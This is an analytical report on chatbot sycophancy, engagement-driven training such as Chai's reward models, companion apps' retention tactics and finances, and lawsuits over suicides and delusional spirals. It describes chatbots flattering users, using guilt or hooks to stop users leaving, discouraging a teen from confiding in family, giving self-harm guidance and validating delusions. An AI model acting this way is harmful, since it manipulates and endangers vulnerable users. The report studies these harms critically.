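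People may not recognise affirmation as flattery when it agrees with what they already think. Participants often called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or honest, and the 2025 version of the paper reports that they used such words about as often for the critical one. The more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its affirmation influenced them. Earlier questionnaire research suggested that people dislike an obsequious manner, but a chatbot can tell users they are right in a neutral tone.

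Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

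So almost half turned the affirming chatbot down, and many who chose it wanted company more than advice. In another experiment by the same team, 391 people talked to either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. The affirming one got clearly higher ratings for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. People can evidently tell comfort from information, but a thumbs-up doesn't record which one they valued. A model trained on it would learn to comfort people who came for advice.

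High ratings can also reflect real quality. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies in which 210 experts compared chatbots' advice on personal problems with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice there again. They weren't involved in the quarrels, so they had less reason than Ruth to enjoy being told they were right. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which suggests that people who missed GPT-4o missed more than its flattery. Still, the experts judged only how the advice read, so their rankings don't show how anyone fared after taking it.

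### Following the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. When the researchers followed up two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

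The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ, and both had roughly returned to their starting scores.

Anderson and colleagues cite this result as a sign that chatbots serve people poorly in personal matters, which is a lot to conclude from one conversation. Twenty minutes with a sensible friend might not affect answers to a depression questionnaire three weeks later either. Since the comparison group also used a chatbot, the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. It also used a filter to replace harmful replies before anyone saw them, but the filter replaced only about one reply in 1,100, and those replies would have reached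 22 people.

In the trial, people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. But the difference was the same when the advice was about a hobby. Either any advice that gets someone to act does some good, or people who take advice tend to speak well of it afterwards. A company that asked Ruth a month later whether the chatbot had helped would get a better signal than her thumbs-up that evening, but still not a reliable measure of benefit.

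In every group, including the one that talked about hobbies instead of problems, between 6 and 8% of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. Claims of harm need a comparison like this, because without one, readers could easily blame the chatbot for all of these cases.

Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how much the chatbot flattered people. They had a model score the transcripts and found no link between overall sycophancy and following the advice. When they split sycophancy into its parts, they found that people who had received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so the result may be due to chance. Or people who invite flattery may also take advice more readily.

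### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the trial that best tests whether the chatbots users approve of also benefit them. They recruited 1,364 people to match the US census and randomly assigned them to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. For three weeks, the people with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

The affirming chatbot did better than the neutral one on every measure close to a thumbs-up. After their sessions, its users felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, people's preference for relationship-seeking chatbots faded, so the appeal of feeling understood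 may last longer than the appeal of a chatbot that seeks a relationship.

Yet the affirming chatbot left people less satisfied with their dealings with other people. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This effect is small. A random person from the affirming group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. Both groups spent the same amount of time with others, and the affirming chatbot didn't make people feel better understood by friends and family or humbler about their own opinions.

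Satisfaction probably fell because other people seemed less understanding compared with the affirming chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers couldn't vary the gap independently, so something else may have caused both. People with the affirming chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them.

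One of the team's shorter experiments shows how this might begin. In it, 592 people discussed a problem once with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about the same problem with someone close to them would go. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. That feeling would be a problem for Ruth, because only her sister can agree to share the hospital visits.

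The longer trial assigned people to chatbots at random, so differences in loneliness or temperament can't easily explain its result. But satisfaction with other people is only one part of wellbeing, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure, without making a firm prediction. The chatbot affirmed people whether or not they deserved it, so some of what the researchers counted as sycophancy was justified support. The trial also lasted only three weeks, while people use ChatGPT for months or years.

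In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some a version that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and some a version that knew nothing about them. People's sense of the chatbot's closeness, competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had, so personalisation mattered less than its critics might expect. However, the researchers had noticed the model escalating the emotion in conversations during a pilot and instructed it to stop, so an ordinary chatbot with a memory might have had a larger effect.

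According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the British trial, access to earlier chats did not make the chatbot more appealing or change people's social and emotional health, but it did make them see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had these details also reported slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. Memory may make a chatbot more influential without making its influence worse. None of these trials combined memory with a reward for pleasing each user, the combination that worried Williams and colleagues.

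### Heavy use and loneliness

Engagement metrics raise the separate question of whether the people who use a chatbot most are doing well. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this together in early 2025. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

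People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less with other people. They also showed more problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences) and, above all, more emotional dependence. A company that measured success by time spent would count their heavy use as a good result.

Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so Fang and colleagues compared people who had been equally lonely at the start. Heavier users still ended up lonelier. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier and spend more time with ChatGPT, even if the chatbot did no harm or made the breakup easier to bear. Loneliness and heavy chatbot use may well increase each other, as earlier research found with loneliness and compulsive internet use.

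The randomised part of the trial gives a more favourable picture of an engaging design. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. A product can therefore attract more use without being worse for people who use it for the same amount of time. However, this comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking longer, and the voice's advantages shrank among heavy users.

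Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The trial also included little of the use that causes most concern. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user 28 minutes. The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 4,000 users and used automated analysis to look for emotional cues in over 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Among Claude's users, signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where people were strongly attached to the chatbot, relied on it to function or treated it as an authority.

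Serious harm to a group that small would barely change the average result in a trial with ordinary volunteers. Suppose that three of the roughly 340 people given an affirming chatbot for three weeks had become less satisfied with other people as a result, by three points out of seven. The average for all 340 would have dropped by less than 0.03, far less than the difference of 0.19 that Ibrahim and colleagues detected. Researchers can't ethically recruit people in crisis and assign them a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, so evidence about the most vulnerable users has to come from other sources.

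## How companion apps are built to bring people back

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character rather than a tool for tasks. Replika, Character.AI and Chai are among the best known. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts them with general assistants. An assistant's session ends once it has answered the question, while a companion maintains an ongoing relationship.

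Customers of a companion app are buying the conversations themselves, whereas a return visit to ChatGPT is at best indirect evidence that the last visit helped. If someone comes home from the hospital and spends an hour talking to a companion, that hour may be all they wanted. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to treat time spent in the app as a measure of quality, and it doesn't need users to rate anything.

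### How Chai turned conversations into a reward

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made these chatbots more engaging, which they considered the critical property of a social chatbot. The model they used, GPT-J, is long obsolete, but the method is simple enough to work with any model.

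The app logged whether users answered each reply, how many more messages they sent, and whether they pressed the button for a different reply. It also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Retention, measured here as the share of new users still active thirty days later, mattered most commercially. But a retention test takes a month, and each user has to keep the same chatbot throughout, so the researchers trained on signals that arrive much sooner.

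Under the main label, a reply was engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set at 2, a conversation with ten replies yields eight engaging replies and two failures, and nobody has to read the replies to label them. A second label marked a reply as a failure if the user asked for a different one. A third was based on users' star ratings.

A small reward model learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Drafting sixteen replies lengthened conversations further, but every doubling of N doubles the computing bill, and even one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%. This method left the chatbot's parameters unchanged. Irvine and colleagues planned to go further and use each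 new batch of conversations to retrain both models in turn, which they called a fly-wheel.

A reward model trained on 12 million replies to predict whether the user would keep talking made conversations 51% longer in A/B tests. The largest increase the paper reports is 70%. The gain from using ten times as much training data was more than double the gain from making the reward model ten times larger, which favours the app that already has the most conversations to learn from.

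In another test, Chai gave groups of new users one of three reward models, or none, for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

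If ten new users in a hundred would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise means that thirteen were.

The reward model designed to encourage long conversations did lengthen them, but it brought back the fewest people of the three. The model designed to avoid replies that users rejected lengthened conversations only a little, but improved retention about twice as much. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, so the two higher retention figures may not differ. Asking for another reply is a kind of thumbs-down, so a signal of dissatisfaction served the company better here than a signal of time spent. Bringing people back may require a somewhat different chatbot from the one that keeps them talking.

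Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish one reply from another. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

The paper is rough, with placeholders where some numbers should be, and the researchers didn't measure users' wellbeing. They assumed that people who talk for longer are captivated, so their labels don't distinguish users who are enjoying themselves from users who keep talking because they can't face going to bed.

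### What happens at goodbye

Labeling replies by whether the conversation continues can favor those that keep a user from going to sleep. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. If the chatbot wishes her goodnight, the reply counts as a failure because the conversation ends, but if it says there is something it has never told her, the reply may count as engaging because she will probably write back.

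If one draft in ten contains such a hook and the reward model always scores those drafts highest, choosing from four drafts would raise the share of replies with a hook from 10% to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Users would see hooks more than three times as often, even though nobody had written one into the app. Training on heart reactions at Meta instead produced more goodbyes.

Many companion apps try to keep people from leaving, whatever the cause. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest. So an app often has a clear signal that its user is about to leave.

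The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers marked the replies that used guilt, pressure, a hook or a similar tactic. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye used at least one of these tactics. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, had none.

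The most common tactic, used in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?", so it seems harsh to call every instance manipulation. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of farewells still got a worse response, such as a character refusing to let the user go.

Chai's low share does not fit well with the view that training on engagement causes this behaviour. Of the five companies, only Chai has researchers who describe rewarding replies that kept users talking, at least in 2023, yet its characters tried the least to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. Developers may have put the behaviour into the chatbots' instructions, or it may have emerged unnoticed from training. Some of it may also come from fiction, in which characters seldom let each other leave quietly.

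To test whether clingy replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, say goodbye, and then leave or carry on as they liked. Jessie's reply to the goodbye varied. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds spent | Intention to quit |
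|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline finding is that such farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. That figure counts messages sent after the hook, against a baseline of almost none, and people stayed for only about a minute and a half. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment, so enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. After the more forceful replies, some people wrote back because they were angry.

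In 250 of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% replied politely. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others wrote "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?", and one participant complained on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide over a break-up.

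Users' annoyance might lead a company to drop the cruder tactics, but it wouldn't lead one to drop the hook, which kept people longest without making them more likely to quit. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same character for a year might find guilt much harder to ignore.

### How the apps earn money

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and sells subscriptions to it. According to the directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, as of December 2026 free users get around 100 messages, a short voice call and a few selfies from their companion. Subscribers get unlimited chat, voice calls and "full memory" for $79.99 a year. The app also sends unprompted check-in messages. A free user may have told her companion a good deal about herself by the time she runs out of messages, so if she subscribes,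 she is paying to continue a relationship she has already begun.

Other apps also carry advertising, which ties their income more directly to the time people spend on them. Character.AI's finances became public when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by its chief executive that the app has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. That is more than four times as long as the heaviest user spent in the trial by OpenAI and MIT. The declaration doesn't make clear whether the average dates from before or after the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

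In August 2026 the app took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had introduced the year before. It was still losing $8–9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of costs, or roughly $6 million a month, more than the app's total revenue.

PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation. So a company doesn't always want more use, though critics of engagement metrics often assume it does. Character.AI earned about 44 cents a month per user, while a Replika subscriber at list price pays $6.67 a month, about fifteen times as much. Someone who subscribes and chats for ten minutes a day is a far better customer than someone who chats free for two hours. A subscription business therefore has reason to build attachment without encouraging long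 conversations. An advertising business has reason to encourage both, as long as each minute's ads earn more than its computing costs.

Companion apps may still be able to make money, even though Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Chai AI (2026) said in a July press release that its annual recurring revenue was $100 million, at a time when Apple was reviewing its app. Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families who blamed it for their teenage children's suicides or self-harm, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company itself said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

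On 2 December 2026, Character.ai named a winning bidder for its platform, which is to keep operating. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing is due later in December.

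Forty state attorneys general had already asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026) notes that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The states also fear that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. A buyer of an app that loses money will be under pressure to earn more from its heaviest users.

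### When Replika changed the subject

Replika also sold erotic roleplay as a subscription feature until 2023, when the company tightened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. Companions that had been flirting with their users now answered, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier study De Freitas also worked on, estimates that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with their companion. For many of them, their partner had suddenly turned cold, and De Freitas and colleagues describe their reactions as resembling grief.

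One sign of emotional dependence on a chatbot is distress when it is gone, but few researchers could ethically test for this by taking a companion away from thousands of attached people. Replika's update came close to such a test. It was imperfect because subscribers had also lost something they had paid for, which can infuriate customers who don't depend on it. But users also grieved, which is unusual when a company cancels a feature. OpenAI's users reacted similarly when they lost GPT-4o, which the company had never sold as a partner.

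A company whose users are attached to its chatbots can therefore hurt them by making its product safer or by going out of business. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's bankruptcy notice, warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward, and directed anyone who needed support to a list of resources.

### Relief now, dependence later

Companions also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research by De Freitas, which found that talking to a companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Some users report much greater benefits, including a man who credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

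It is also unclear whether companions are addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of the same design with 183 people. Four weeks after that trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

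However, those people hadn't sought out a companion. The same paper cites a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, in which 90% of users were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. Many were probably already lonely when they signed up, so the figure doesn't prove that the apps caused their loneliness, and a trial with ordinary volunteers is weak evidence about people like them.

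The affirming, non-judgemental replies that bring people relief may also make them dependent. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), such replies encourage people to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots made people more comfortable sharing personal information and more inclined to discuss their problems with the chatbot between sessions. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, so a company can get most of the effect without making its chatbot cloying.

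A companion app can relieve a user's loneliness and still make her dependent on it. Suppose Ruth's loneliness is 50 on a 100-point scale, and an evening with the app lowers it by 10 points until morning. Because of those evenings, she calls her friends less, and her usual loneliness rises by half a point a week. After twenty weeks, it is 60 before she opens the app and 50 afterwards.

A researcher who questioned Ruth before and after any conversation would find that her loneliness fell by 10 points, and a one-week trial would almost certainly miss the half-point rise. But Ruth now needs the app to feel as she used to feel without it, and if the company closes it, she will be lonelier than when she started.

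Another user could instead become less lonely, if feeling heard gives him the confidence to ring people. Chai's labels wouldn't distinguish him from Ruth while both chatted every evening. Once he has his friends back and stops opening the app, his absence lowers the retention rate.

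## Reported harms to vulnerable users and the lawsuits over them

Evidence about the worst harms comes mainly from families, reporters, company estimates and court filings. By December 2026, families and state governments had brought dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. The complaints contain allegations that lawyers chose to help win their cases, and judges have mostly decided whether cases can go ahead, not whether a chatbot hurt anyone. The few points the companies have conceded are more reliable evidence.

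### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. In 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, alleging that his conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, where two of Character.AI's co-founders had worked before starting the company. Google rehired both in August 2024, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026).

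Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot produces speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive. As the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, the court agreed in 2025 that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech.

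The company also argued that it provides a service, not a product. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, but that rule generally doesn't cover services. The court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features, and it let those claims proceed. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to challenge how a company built its chatbot instead of what the chatbot said in a particular conversation, for example by alleging that the company trained it to flatter people.

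Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in 2023. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Settling is not an admission of liability, and it means no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, and in October released passages of the complaint that had been blacked out. The passages allege that in 2025 some of the app's characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. According to the complaint, some of the users were children, but it doesn't give the ages of the people in its examples, and Oberoi notes that the circumstances remain unclear. One example comes from an email a user sent to the company's help center in March 2025, so if the email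 is genuine, Character.AI was warned directly.

Several of the quoted replies insult the user, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Users who complain to a help center about an abusive chatbot are expressing disapproval, so training on ratings should make such replies rarer. Training on an engagement metric might not, because a user who replies in anger still counts as engaged. The characters may also have been playing cruel roles in a story, though that would be a poor excuse if the user was a child asking about her weight.

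Character.AI has since stopped minors from having open-ended chats and added tools for users who mention self-harm. Oberoi, a reporter, tried to reproduce the alleged behavior and couldn't. A single attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the company's claim that it has tightened its safeguards.

### Two teenagers who talked to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and its last messages to him before his death in April included practical instructions.

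Discouraging a boy from confiding in his family is closer to fostering emotional dependence, in which a chatbot displaces other people, than to flattery. In this case, his family were the people best able to help him.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and seven more cases followed in November. The lawyers who brought those seven wrote, in a memorandum that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), that all eight cases allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. The features they blame are a memory that accumulates intimate details, imitation of human empathy, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a tendency to press users to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability that can replace human relationships.

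OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. After his parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This matters because people who depend on a chatbot most need those safeguards and tend to have the longest conversations.

Adam's conversations about suicide began more than three weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, so the update can't have started them. His case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI's chief executive later described as too sycophantic.

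Mathias Habib, from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helps represent his family, describes him as a healthy boy at the top of his class, with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, without being asked, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The family's lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide.

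Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). Mathias was religious, a peacemaker among his friends and bad at lying. His father believes ChatGPT persuaded him that someone with such a character was bound to suffer. Mathias wrote on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN."

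If his father is right, ChatGPT praised Mathias's character and gave it as the reason he would be unhappy. A safety filter would have trouble catching such a reply, because it can be thoughtful and complimentary without mentioning self-harm, and the damage would come from three months of similar replies. But the word count is weak evidence, because it doesn't separate the boy's words from the chatbot's, and a teenager discussing Aristotle would use both terms often anyway.

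The family argues in its complaint that ChatGPT is designed to maximize engagement and that developing minds are not equipped to handle it. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT has said that the company has no particular incentive to maximize the time people spend using the product. Internal documents disclosed in the lawsuit may show whether that is true.

### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs grow over a long exchange because the chatbot keeps affirming them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a young mother in Maine she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a formula that would break the internet. It advised the recruiter to warn national security agencies.

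A chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), it fed a suspicion he already had, said he could escape only by "unplugging his mind", and told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication.

A simplified calculation shows how a fairly sensible person could become convinced that he has made a breakthrough. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his formula is revolutionary, so the odds are 1 to 99. He asks ChatGPT, which calls the idea promising, and he treats this as slight evidence by multiplying his odds by 1.2. If he does the same after each of 40 encouraging replies, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, to roughly 15 to 1. He is then 94% sure.

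He is wrong to treat the replies as evidence. If the chatbot would have encouraged him whether or not the formula worked, he should still think it has a 1% chance of working. But he can't see how the chatbot would have answered someone with a better or worse formula. Its endorsements may also lead to more endorsements, since it writes each reply as a continuation of everything above it, and after 40 turns that includes 39 endorsements.

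Some of these spirals have harmed people who weren't using the chatbot. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate has sued OpenAI, and so has Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". OpenAI failed to stop the family's suit, but the decision to let it proceed doesn't establish that the allegation is true.

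In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. He had recently left a mental health facility. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. The case involves an externality, because the chatbot's replies to him could put her at risk and she had no say in them.

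Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. If their lawyers' account is accurate, such a spiral can start from quite different needs, including ones less obviously emotional than Hill's.

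By late November 2025, the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters counted the cases they could find, so the figure can't show how common such crises are. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them.

OpenAI had early signs of the problem. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and had not begun looking for distress, so the company could not tell how many people were affected.

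Some OpenAI staff had been worried long before. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account could matter in court because the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users about dangers it knew of.

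### How many people may be at risk

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a statistical sample of conversations to estimate what share of its users showed signs of trouble. It published the results that October. The table converts these shares to numbers of people, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
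|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. Because the signs are so rare, small errors can also change the numbers a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would make up 400,000 of the 560,000 users counted. The analysis would also miss anyone whose illness doesn't show in what they type.

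The number of people affected in a year also can't be calculated from weekly figures alone. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If different people did each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere between the two, and OpenAI would have to follow individual users over time to find it.

The figure of 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania in their chats doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them ill. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times that figure. A service this large would have hundreds of thousands of users in such states even if it had no effect on anyone's mind.

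The estimates are also a poor basis for judging GPT-4o, because OpenAI took its sample after replacing that model with the less flattering GPT-5. The rates may have been higher in the spring, when the company wasn't measuring them.

Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They argued that the people most vulnerable to constant validation are those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population. That would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Most of them will never have a crisis. This is an estimate of how many people could be susceptible, whereas OpenAI was trying to count those already showing signs.

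### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 of them into one coordinated proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). Coordination lets one judge handle evidence and legal arguments that the cases share. OpenAI supported it, while Adam Raine's father and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy made no finding about ChatGPT and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

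In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December.

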